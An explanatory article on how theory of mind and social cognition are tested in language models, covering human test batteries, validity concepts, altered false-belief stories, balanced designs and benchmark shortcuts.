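# Evaluating social cognition in language models with more than one test

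## Social cognition, its tests, and what makes a test valid

Social cognition is the set of abilities people use to understand and deal with one another, such as reading beliefs, intentions and emotions, or working out what an indirect remark means. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in children and clinical groups, using short stories, puppet scenes and photographs. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given many of the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models are trained on very large amounts of text to predict text. Researchers have disagreed about whether the models understand other minds, often basing their conclusions on a single kind of test.

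Most of the argument concerns theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on chimpanzees. Theory of mind is narrower than social cognition. In *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020) distinguish it from empathy, which they define as catching another person's emotion while knowing that it is the other person's. They also distinguish it from recognising an emotion in a face or tone of voice, which they treat as a lower, perceptual process. The review leaves out moral reasoning and cooperation because they draw on theory of mind but also involve much else.

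Beaudoin and colleagues found 220 tests used with children under six in 830 studies. They sorted the tests by the mental state involved and called the result Abilities in Theory of Mind Space, or ATOMS. It has seven categories, which divide into 39 narrower abilities.

| Category | Example of what a person has to grasp | Share of the 830 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Someone who did not see an object move will look for it in the old place | 75.5% |
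| Emotions | A boy who dislikes his present may smile to hide it | 23.9% |
| Desires | An adult may want the food that the child finds disgusting | 21.4% |
| Knowledge | Someone who has not looked into a box does not know what is in it | 19.6% |
| Percepts | A person across the table sees the other side of the card | 11.7% |
| Intentions | An adult who fumbles with a toy was trying to pull it apart | 4.3% |
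| Non-literal communication | A guest praises a bad meal to spare the cook's feelings | 3.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many studies used several tests. They are also very uneven, and when a study reports that children of some age "have theory of mind", the evidence is usually a test about beliefs. The categories also overlap. In one story, a character is delighted to see a can of her favourite drink, not knowing that someone has swapped the contents, and the child has to combine a belief, a desire and an emotion. Beaudoin and colleagues put each test in the category that fits it best. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used ATOMS to sort tests for language models, but gave each test every category that seemed relevant.

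### The main tests

In a false-belief task, a character's belief no longer matches the facts, and the participant says what the character will do or think. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally comes back. The participant must say where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, but a child who answers from their own knowledge says the box. Children typically begin to pass between the ages of three and five.

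Another version uses a container with unexpected contents. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) discusses an item in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, so she should believe that it holds chocolate. Second-order tasks test reasoning about what one person thinks another person thinks. Suppose Sally watched through the window while Anne moved the marble, and Anne did not notice. Sally now knows where the marble is, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is still in the basket. Children get better at second-order questions between five and six.

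A faux pas is a remark that unintentionally hurts someone because the speaker did not know something or had forgotten it. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave people and models a set of faux pas stories. In one, Jill has just put up new curtains when her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. Four questions follow: whether somebody said something they should not have said, what it was, a check on the events of the story, and whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, which is the key question. To understand the scene, a reader has to keep track of both Lisa's ignorance and Jill's hurt. In the standard test, though, the answer to the first question is always yes and the answer to the key question is always no.

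The hinting task and irony tests concern people who mean something other than what they say. *Large language models for autism*, a study that developed its own stories with clinical psychologists, gives short examples of both. In the hinting example, Camila is busy and mentions that the puppy needs to go out, and the participant has to work out that she wants her husband to take it. In the irony example, Melissa finds an employee watching a film and remarks that he is "working particularly hard today", and the participant has to see that she means the opposite.

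In the Strange Stories test, which the psychologist Francesca Happé devised for older and more able participants, a character says something that is not literally true and the participant explains why. In one example, from *Theory of Mind Deficit versus Faulty Procedural Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, Ann's mother brings Ann her favourite food, Ann keeps watching television without thanking her, and her mother says, "That's what I call politeness!" Other stories involve lies, persuasion or double bluff. Markers give up to two points, depending on how complete the explanation is and whether it refers to what the character thinks or wants.

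The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or Eyes Test, uses photographs instead of stories. It shows 36 black-and-white photographs of the region around a person's eyes, each with four words, and the participant picks the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. The photographs came from magazines, so there was no independent record of what the people in them felt. According to Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025) in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, the test's makers proposed a target word for each picture and kept the picture if at least half of 225 participants chose that word and no more than a quarter chose the same wrong one. The correct answer is therefore the word that most people in one British study chose. In a study in China, more than 60 per cent of participants preferred a word that the key counts as wrong,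 and the researchers changed the key. The Eyes Test is also hard to classify under the distinction that Beaudoin and colleagues draw between theory of mind and the recognition of emotion in faces.

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test transfers poorly to text. Describing the eyes as "a wary look" gives the answer away, while listing eyelid and eyebrow positions leaves out most of what a viewer uses, so only models that accept images can take the test in anything like its original form. In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) gave it to GPT-4o 25 times with the faces upright and 25 times with the faces upside down. GPT-4o did better than 51 adults on the upright faces and worse on the inverted ones. Inversion lowered people's accuracy by about 15 per cent and GPT-4o's by more than 50 per cent.

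### Giving a test to a language model

Stories convert to text more easily than photographs do, but the wording can add cues. Many false-belief tasks began as scenes acted out with dolls, where a child decides for herself what to attend to, whereas a reader assumes that the writer mentioned each detail for a reason. Hu and colleagues illustrate this by adding to the popcorn story that Sam cannot taste what is in the bag. Someone watching the scene would learn nothing new from this, but a reader may infer that Sam has only the label to go on. They find a similar problem in a published item about a mislabelled hard drive, where the word "confusingly" primes the reader to expect a confused character.

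Once there is a text, a researcher has to decide what counts as the model's answer. The free answer is the method closest to the human test. Strachan and colleagues gave each model their stories in 15 separate chats per test. The models kept no memory between chats, so the researchers could treat each chat roughly as a new participant. Five experimenters then marked the answers. Where two of them marked the same answers, they agreed over 95 per cent of the time, though somewhat less on the Strange Stories. Free answers are slow to mark, but they show what kind of mistake a model makes. For example, GPT-4 often replied that the story did not make clear whether Lisa knew about the curtains. The marking scheme counts both this reply and "yes, she knew" as wrong.

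Multiple-choice questions don't require anyone to judge the answers, but they allow guessing. With four options, a respondent that understands nothing still gets a quarter of the items right on average. The options can also give away the answer. If the correct option tends to share more words with the question than the wrong ones do, a model can pick it by matching words.

A third method never has the model write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Researchers can therefore feed in the story and the question and read off how probable the model finds each answer option as a continuation. Tsvilodub and colleagues scored 48 models in this way. For an option made up of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, following a prompt x, the score is

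score = (1/n) × [log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The division by n corrects for length. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a long answer piles up a lower total merely by being long. Take a two-token option with log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.5, and a four-token option with −0.8 for each token. The totals are −2.0 and −3.2, which favours the short option; the averages are −1.0 and −0.8, which favours the long one. The same model can thus pass or fail an item because of a decision about arithmetic, and Tsvilodub and colleagues list their scoring rule among the choices that could have affected their results. The method also requires access to the probabilities. Researchers have that with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and often lack it with a closed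 model, which outsiders can reach only by sending inputs and reading outputs.

All of these formats impose auxiliary demands, which are things a test requires besides the ability it targets. A model may lose track of a long story or fail to follow the instruction to reply with a single letter, and its score then falls for reasons unrelated to its understanding of other minds.

### What a control question is for

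Control questions help show why a respondent passed or failed. In some stories in Strachan and colleagues' false-belief test, a second character moved a different object, so the absent character's belief remained true. A respondent that still names the new location is probably just repeating the last place in the story. Researchers often pair Strange Stories with Physical Stories, as in *Promoting Mentalizing in Pupils by Acting on Teachers*. A child can explain a Physical Story without mentioning anybody's thoughts, so a child who fails both kinds may just have trouble with stories. Some scoring rules also include a control. On one benchmark (a fixed set of items scored the same way for every model), Tsvilodub and colleagues gave credit only when a model got both the false-belief and the true-belief version of a situation right.

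Controls matter just as much when the respondent succeeds. If a faux pas test had twenty stories, each with a remark like Lisa's, and asked whether somebody said something they should not have said, a simple program could score 100 per cent by answering yes whenever it found a rude word such as "horrible". It would do so without tracking what Lisa knew. Adding stories without a faux pas would not expose the program if those stories also lacked rude words, because it would correctly answer no. To break the link between rude words and faux pas, some stories should include a rude word that offends nobody, such as Lisa calling the weather horrible. Others should include a faux pas without a rude word, such as a guest mentioning a surprise party to the person it is for.

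On the standard faux pas test, LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, scored higher than people. Strachan and colleagues then wrote new stories in three versions: one with a faux pas, one with a neutral remark, and one in which the speaker evidently knew the relevant fact. LLaMA2-70B reported an offensive remark in every version of every story. GPT-3.5 did so in 71 per cent of the neutral cases, compared with 19 per cent for people and 15 per cent for GPT-4. Newer models have replaced all three, but a faux pas test without such controls could just as easily overstate a new model's ability.

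### Reliability and validity

Psychologists would call the rude-word test reliable but not valid. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, whether with a second sitting, a second marker or a second set of similar items. The rude-word program is perfectly reliable because it gives the same answers every time. Validity concerns what the score means. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places the two on one scale, with reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Running a model through the same stories fifteen times can therefore provide evidence only of reliability.

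Even basic evidence of reliability is often missing for the human tests. Beaudoin and colleagues reviewed 220 measures and found figures on test-retest reliability for only 18 and on agreement between markers for 62.

The idea of construct validity comes from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety or theory of mind, that nobody observes directly and that a test is meant to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that attribute. It hardly matters to an employer who uses a block-stacking test to pick good workers, because the employer needs to know only whether people with higher scores do better work. But anxiety has no agreed measure against which to check an anxiety test, so the evidence has to come from many partial sources.

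Cronbach and Meehl give an invented example in which scores on test X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) X could measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies show that X also correlates .45 with ratings of tenseness by people who know the students and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Only the anxiety interpretation predicts this whole pattern. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that links a construct to observations and to other constructs. They add that researchers should report the degree of validity and never simply conclude that the test "is valid".

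Campbell and Fiske named two parts of such a pattern. One is convergent validity, which is agreement between different tests meant to measure the same construct. If the faux pas test measures theory of mind, respondents who do well on it should tend to do well on hinting and false belief. The rude-word program would fail this check because it can't answer questions about Camila's puppy or Sally's marble. Agreement is weaker evidence when the tests share a format, because skill at multiple choice, for example, raises scores on all the tests that use it. Disagreement is also hard to interpret because, as Cronbach and Meehl point out, the fault may lie in either test or in the construct.

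Discriminant validity is evidence that a test is not just measuring something else. For a faux pas test, that something else could be the ability to spot rude words, general language ability or reading comprehension. Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a test without discriminant validity is a test of social intelligence from the early twentieth century. Scores on its section on recognising mental states correlated .47 with an ordinary vocabulary test, but only .31 and .23 with its sections on sense of humour and on memory for names and faces. The sections had more in common with general mental alertness than with one another, and the data did not support treating social intelligence as a separate ability. This problem is more serious for language models, since a model that is good with language is likely to do better on almost any written test.

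Predictive validity is how well a score predicts behaviour outside the test. For a chatbot, one might check whether a high faux pas score goes with tact when the model helps someone write to a grieving colleague. Cronbach and Meehl describe a related check that involves coaching. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their test scores, the test may well measure intellectual functioning, but if only the scores rise, the test measures it poorly. The same reasoning applies to a model trained on faux pas stories. Among the children's tests, Beaudoin and colleagues found only ten that researchers had explicitly checked for a link with social ability and shown to have one.

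### Behaviour matching and computation matching

Even if a much better faux pas test passed all of these checks, and a model answered every item as people do, two researchers could still disagree about whether the model has theory of mind. Hu and colleagues think that much of the dispute over language models is of this kind. When someone observes another person's action A, they infer that person's mental state M by some mental process f, so that M = f(A). A model that reads about the same action arrives at M′ by its own process f′. Under behaviour matching, the model has theory of mind if its answers match people's (M′ = M). Under computation matching, its process must also match theirs, at least in kind (f′ = f).

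They use multiplication as a comparison. A program that looks up products in a stored table gives the same answers as someone who works them out, as long as the numbers are in the table. Whether it "can multiply" depends on the standard used. They also imagine an engineer who hears of the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and touches its own head. The engineer builds a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot passes, but this doesn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is worthless for children.

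Psychologists disagree about what f is in people. On one influential account, people hold a rough theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and use Bayes' rule to infer a mental state M from an action A: P(M | A) is proportional to P(A | M) × P(M). In the curtain story, a reader considers how likely a best friend would be to call the curtains horrible, say 2 per cent if she knew they were new and 30 per cent if she did not. If both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that Lisa did not know is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), or about 94 per cent. Other psychologists propose that people simulate what they themselves would have been thinking, or that they go fairly directly from visible cues to mental states. The claim that the model uses the human computation is therefore weaker than the claim that it uses a theory of this kind, and both are stronger than the claim that it gives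 the human answers.

Cronbach and Meehl described the general problem in 1955. If one psychologist means open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can persuade the second that a test measures aggressiveness and persuade the first that it does not. Similarly, two researchers can accept the same test scores and disagree about whether a model has theory of mind. If the model scores at human level on every test, a researcher who holds to behaviour matching will say that it has the ability. A colleague who holds to computation matching will reply that nobody has yet shown how the model gets its answers, and may add that people can pass several of the classic tests without reasoning about mental states.

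Hu and colleagues side with computation matching. Theory of mind supports an unlimited range of behaviour, and testing it one behaviour at a time is like trying to list every multiplication problem. A drawback of this position is that it holds models to a standard that psychologists cannot yet state for people, who may use shortcuts too. Behaviour is still relevant. If a model passes standard false-belief items but fails slightly altered ones, there is some reason to doubt that it reasons as people do, although people also find some of the altered items hard.

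Mistakes can also provide information that is missing from accuracy figures. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching how people go about a test, because a low mathematics score means something different if the pupils kept misreading the questions. In the Eyes Test study, GPT-4o's errors resembled people's on upright faces but not on inverted ones. People who misread a threatening face tended to call it angry whichever way up it was, while GPT-4o systematically called the inverted face scared, the mistake people were least likely to make.

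## How much the false-belief task shows on its own

A researcher who takes a false-belief score as evidence that a language model understands other minds relies on three premises:

1. The model passes the false-belief task.
2. In people, passing the task indicates an ability to represent what someone else believes.
3. In language models, passing indicates the same ability.

If all three hold, the model can represent beliefs. Few researchers dispute the scores, since many models pass the standard stories. The claim about people is less secure than the task's popularity suggests. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) mention long-standing criticisms that the task is too narrow, because it ignores emotions and intentions, and too broad, because a child also needs other abilities to pass it, such as holding back the obvious answer.

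When a five-year-old says that Sally will look in the basket, the child has probably considered what Sally believes. A language model, unlike a five-year-old, may have read hundreds of stories about hidden marbles. Trott and colleagues estimate that a child hears 30 to 110 million words by the age of ten, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from more than 200 billion. The model may still be able to reason about beliefs, but its training gives it more ways to answer correctly without doing so. The weakest part of the argument is therefore the assumption that a correct answer is as good evidence of this ability in a model as it is in a person.

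Michal Kosinski, who reported some of the first passes by language models, argued that either the tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists need to rethink the tests they use on children. He accepted the first option. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) disagrees that these are the only options. A false-belief test can be valid for people and still be a poor guide to machines, just as a robot can pass the mirror test without recognising itself.

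Trott and colleagues call Ullman's position "differential construct validity". They contrast it with the "duck test" position, which is a version of behaviour matching, and with "axiomatic rejection". Axiomatic rejection holds that a language model cannot track beliefs whatever its score, perhaps because it has no body or social life. No result will persuade someone who holds that view, but a model's performance on changed versions of the story matters to everyone else. It matters even on the duck test, because a model that passes only the familiar version is not behaving like a person.

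### The dispute over altered stories

In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam has a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" a probability of 100 per cent as the word for what Sam sees when she opens the bag, and "chocolate" 99 per cent as the word for what she believes is in it, so it evidently did more than repeat one of the two words. Kosinski later tested newer models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks for the version Kosinski published in 2024, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do.

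Ullman altered the stories so that the character should know the truth. For example, he made the bag transparent or had a trusted friend tell Sam to ignore the label. GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99 per cent probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, although he had moved it himself. Some answers depended on trivial features of the text. In one story, Sam is delighted with her transparent bag, and Ullman asked what she loves eating. GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, but in an earlier run it had favoured chocolate, apparently because of an extra space in the text.

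Ullman argues that a few failures should count for more than a long run of passes. A program that looks up products in a stored table may get a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right and then fail completely on 213 × 261, and an average of 99 per cent would hide that failure.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, turned Ullman's examples into a larger test. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner.) On Kosinski's original stories about a moved object, GPT-4 answered 97.5 per cent of the belief questions correctly. When the containers were transparent, or the object lay on them instead of in them, it got none right. A model could score 50 per cent by guessing between the two locations, but GPT-4 kept giving the answer that would have been right in the original version. An older model, text-davinci-002,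 had scored 66.7 and 71.4 per cent on these two alterations respectively.

Shapira and colleagues suggest several shortcuts that could produce this pattern. People rarely write down what is obvious, so a story in which John knows exactly where his cat is would be unusual, and a model trained to predict text may expect him to be mistaken. Training a model to be helpful could make things worse if it leads the model to treat every detail as important, including a label that the character cannot read.

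Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, is another possibility. Shapira and colleagues could not check for it because OpenAI does not publish GPT-4's training data, but they note that OpenAI had acknowledged training the model on test items from a different benchmark. Writing new stories prevents a model from repeating a memorised answer, but it does not help much if the model has memorised the plot.

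In 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a program called ExploreToM to search automatically for difficult stories, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell as low as 9 per cent. Such a search will find difficult stories for almost any respondent, so a low score shows that a model fails on some stories but not how often it would fail on ordinary ones. Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, list a best score of 74 per cent for ExploreToM. They list no human results for it or for Shapira and colleagues' altered stories, so it isn't clear how well people would have done on either.

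### Why failing is ambiguous too

Altered stories often require more of the reader than the originals. To see that Sam knows what is in a transparent bag, a reader has to infer that people can see into it, that Sam looked, and that she recognised the contents. These inferences may be auxiliary demands, in which case a model could fail at one of them and still be able to reason about beliefs.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by spelling out one step at a time. They used 14 stories about transparent containers and ran each version of each story 20 times.

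| What the story spells out | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only that the container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| The character looks at it after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

The sentence about recognising the label was a control. It differs from the most helpful sentence only in what the character recognises, so the longer story alone cannot explain the gain. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 understood transparency well enough but failed to infer that a person who looks at something in plain view recognises it. GPT-3.5 reached only 54 per cent with the same help, so it must have had other problems.

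It is debatable whether this inference is an auxiliary demand. Beaudoin and colleagues' classification of theory of mind includes both percepts and knowledge, and a child who doesn't realise that people learn about things by seeing them lacks part of the ability. On that view, the added sentence supplied some of what the test was meant to measure. The experiment still narrows down the failure a great deal, which a score of 20 per cent alone does not.

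The other difficulty with counting failures is that people fail too. Shapira and colleagues hold that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. When Trott and colleagues gave adults one short story each, about one in six of those who had passed two attention checks got the belief question wrong. Under the same rule, these adults would not have theory of mind in general, but nobody would conclude that they cannot represent beliefs.

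### Reasoning models on altered stories

Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which they train to write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four: Claude, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and Grok-3-mini. Ullman's items had been public for years and could have been in the training data, so the researchers wrote a new story for each kind of alteration. A model earned full credit for a correct answer with correct reasoning, and half credit if it came close or corrected itself when they asked why.

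The table sets their results beside Ullman's. The stories and the scoring differ, so the columns allow only a rough comparison.

| Alteration | GPT-3.5: probability of the wrong belief | Four reasoning models: average credit | Claude with reasoning switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labelled container is transparent | 95% | 94% | 50% |
| The character cannot read | 98% | 81% | 75% |
| A trusted friend reveals the contents | 97% | 94% | 100% |
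| The character filled the container and wrote the label | 87% | 88% | 50% |
| Someone moves an object between transparent containers | 94% | 13% | 0% |
| The object lies on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| The character hears about the move by phone | 97% | 100% | 75% |

Newer models have little difficulty with most of the alterations that GPT-3.5 failed on, and Claude generally did better with reasoning than without it. De Haan and colleagues think the newer models more reliably find a solution that was already within their reach, and have not acquired a new kind of reasoning about minds. Comparing the same models before and after their reasoning training would test this better, but for Claude the team could only switch the reasoning off.

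None of the four models solved either story in which the moved object is in plain view. In one of them, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. In its written reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. It seems to have followed the familiar plot and overlooked the details. De Haan and colleagues suggest instead that a reader has to picture the room to notice that Adu will see the flower as he comes in.

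The models' failure may also be partly due to the wording. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room when he gets back. The new version leaves this out, and Adu simply enters without knowing what happened while he was away. Some people might well answer that he would try the chest first. Without human answers to the same story, it is hard to say how much the models' failure means. All four models now have successors, so these 2025 scores are not a current ranking.

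### A design that catches simple rules

An altered story can reveal that a model relies on something other than the character's belief, but a handful of alterations will not identify what. Trott and colleagues approached the problem by varying several features of the same stories independently. They wrote 12 scenarios in which one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. In one, Sean puts his book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. Each scenario exists in 16 versions, which differ in four respects:

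- Sean either watches Anna move the book (a true-belief story) or is out of the room (a false-belief story).
- The last sentence begins either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the".
- The first location that the text mentions is either the box or the basket.
- The last location that it mentions is either the box or the basket.

Every version mentions each location twice. Each of the four features has two options, so there are 12 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192 passages, half of them false-belief stories and half true-belief stories.

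Suppose a model always names the original location, here the box. In all 96 false-belief passages that is the right answer, so it scores 100 per cent. In all 96 true-belief passages Sean knows that the book is in the basket, so it scores 0. Over the whole set it gets 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. A researcher who had used only the false-belief half would have reported a perfect result. Other simple rules also end up at 50 per cent, each with its own pattern:

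| Rule | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | All 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the original location | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Name the new location | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Name the location mentioned last | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Original location after "thinks", new location otherwise | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
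| Name the last place where the character saw the object | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Lopsided scores also occur in practice. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results for a different benchmark of Sally-Anne stories. OpenAI's o1-preview got 100 per cent of the false-belief questions right and 36 per cent of the true-belief questions. GPT-4o got 38.5 per cent of the false-belief questions right and 80.5 per cent of the true-belief questions. A researcher who reported only one type of question could make either model look far better than the other.

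On the 192 passages, a version of GPT-3 chose the right location 74.5 per cent of the time, and its probabilities shifted in the right direction depending on whether the character had seen the move. People were right 82.7 per cent of the time, after Trott and colleagues excluded nearly half of the 1,156 people they had recruited online, mostly for getting at least one of two attention questions about the object's actual location wrong. Before any exclusions, human accuracy was 55.8 per cent, well below GPT-3's. The exclusions seem justified, since three quarters of the wrong answers to those questions named neither location. But a gap of eight points between a model and people could shrink or grow with the rules for screening participants.

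### Results from the balanced stories

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the same passages to 41 open-weight models from five families and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the two locations. In 14 models, what the character knew made a statistically reliable difference, always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4 per cent. The best models reached 74.5 per cent, which matches GPT-3 but is lower than human accuracy. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The sample contains none of the strongest closed models, so the results provide little evidence about the upper limit of what language models can do. They do show how far the finding about GPT-3 extends to other models, most of which did worse.

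Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used the passages with 17 open-weight models and looked more closely at the wording of the last sentence. The word "thinks" made models more accurate on false-belief stories and less accurate on true-belief ones. The effect is easy to see in OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers have published the training data. These are the scores at the end of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text:

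| Size (parameters) | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | All 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 75% | 77% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 4% | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 54% | 19% | 90% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 83% | 35% | 75% | 73% |

When the stories end in "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model names the original location in 94 per cent of the false-belief stories and 81 per cent of the true-belief stories, so what the character saw makes little difference. If it were tested only on the false-belief stories, the model would seem to have nearly mastered the task. When the stories end in "goes to get", the figures are 54 and 10 per cent, a much larger difference. The model does respond to the character's knowledge, but a single verb can mask that response.

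Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute the effect to how people use the verb "thinks". People who say "Alex thinks Bo went to the shop" usually doubt that Bo went or know that Bo didn't. Otherwise, they would say "Alex knows". A model that has learned this pattern from text will predict a mistaken belief whenever "thinks" appears. Among the 17 models, further training to follow instructions weakened the effect somewhat, while training for reasoning strengthened it. The researchers did not find the stories in OLMo 2's training data, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. They think it may still have learned the general plot from similar stories.

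Trott and colleagues found in their 2026 study that people make the same error as models and are more likely to name the original location after "thinks". The size of the effect put people almost exactly in the middle of the 41 models, so it doesn't prove that models reason differently from people. But people responded much more strongly than any of the models to what the character knew.

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested copies of OLMo 2 and an older model family, Pythia, that the developers had saved during training. Pythia models stayed at chance even with 12 billion parameters, probably because they were trained on less than a tenth as much text as OLMo 2. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, late in pre-training. In the larger one, accuracy on false-belief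 stories with "goes to get" rose suddenly at about the same time as accuracy on true-belief stories with "thinks" fell.

Rivière and colleagues also asked the models about plain facts, because a reader who can work out where David thinks the wine is should know who moved it. Somewhat reassuringly, the 13-billion-parameter model learned to say where the wine was at the start and end of the story before it got good at the belief questions. Yet it was poor at naming the character who first put the wine away. It also favoured the original location after "Marta thinks", although Marta moves the wine in every version and so always knows where it is. It got Marta's belief wrong more often when David's belief was false, as if it had mixed up the two characters. GPT-3.5 had made a similar mistake about Mark and the cat three years earlier.

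These results fit neither a model that has only memorised answers nor one that keeps a consistent record of who knows what. The process may not be specific to reasoning about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found parts of one open-weight model that respond similarly to false beliefs and out-of-date photographs.

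### Patterns that people don't notice

The balanced stories guard against rules that their designers thought of. Other rules that nobody has noticed may also work on a benchmark, such as choosing the option that shares the most words with the question. People who check the questions for errors are unlikely to spot this, because they don't answer by matching words.

Soubki and Rambow distinguish human validation, which looks for flaws that people can see, from machine validation, which looks for patterns that only a machine would exploit. They surveyed 16 studies that had introduced theory-of-mind tests for language models since 2020. Almost all had done some human validation, but fewer than half had done any machine validation. All the studies that reported a model doing better than people had done no machine validation.

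One method of machine validation is to train a small, old model on part of a benchmark and test it on the rest. If it scores very well, the benchmark is either easy or full of exploitable patterns. Soubki and Rambow did this on four of the benchmarks with BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5-base, which have 110 to 250 million parameters. On SimpleToM and BigToM, where earlier studies had reported very high scores for large models, the three small models averaged between 93 and 100 per cent. On the other two, FANToM and Common-ToM, they averaged between 49 and 66 per cent.

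A near-perfect score from GPT-2, which came out in 2019, is good reason to distrust a benchmark, but it is weaker evidence about any particular large model. The small models were trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark, while large models usually answer without such training. The result therefore shows that a shortcut may be available, but not that GPT-4 or a newer model used it. The pattern across the 16 studies also has more than one possible explanation, since researchers who worry about shortcuts probably write harder questions. Where a study had no human results, Soubki and Rambow had to guess whether models had beaten people.

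Soubki and Rambow think language models plainly can infer mental states, but they are troubled by how inconsistent the models are across situations that seem alike. Researchers who study chimpanzees have had a related problem for decades, because an ape that seems to know what a rival can see may just be reacting to the position of the rival's head. Trott and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosopher Marta Halina to use many experiments in which the rival fails to see for different reasons, such as closed eyes, a turned head or a barrier. If an ape treats all of these cases alike, it is probably not just reacting to head position.

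Trott and colleagues recommend the same approach for language models. They would credit a model with the ability if its answers fit the characters' beliefs across a wide range of experiments and materials, provided they would also credit a person who gave the same results. The 192 passages are too uniform to meet this standard, since in every one somebody moves an object from one place to another.

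## Whether human tests of social cognition measure one ability

Giving a model more kinds of tests is only informative if researchers know how the tests relate to one another. If a model does well on false belief tests and badly on faux pas tests, its theory of mind may be patchy, or the two tests may measure different things. Studies of the tests' convergent validity in people can help show which explanation is more likely.

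Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave preschoolers, school-aged children and adults a varied set of tests, including false-belief tasks, the Eyes Test and a test of pragmatic language (understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words). Correlations between the tests were minimal at all three ages. Scores varied widely on every test, so the low correlations can't be explained by everyone passing.

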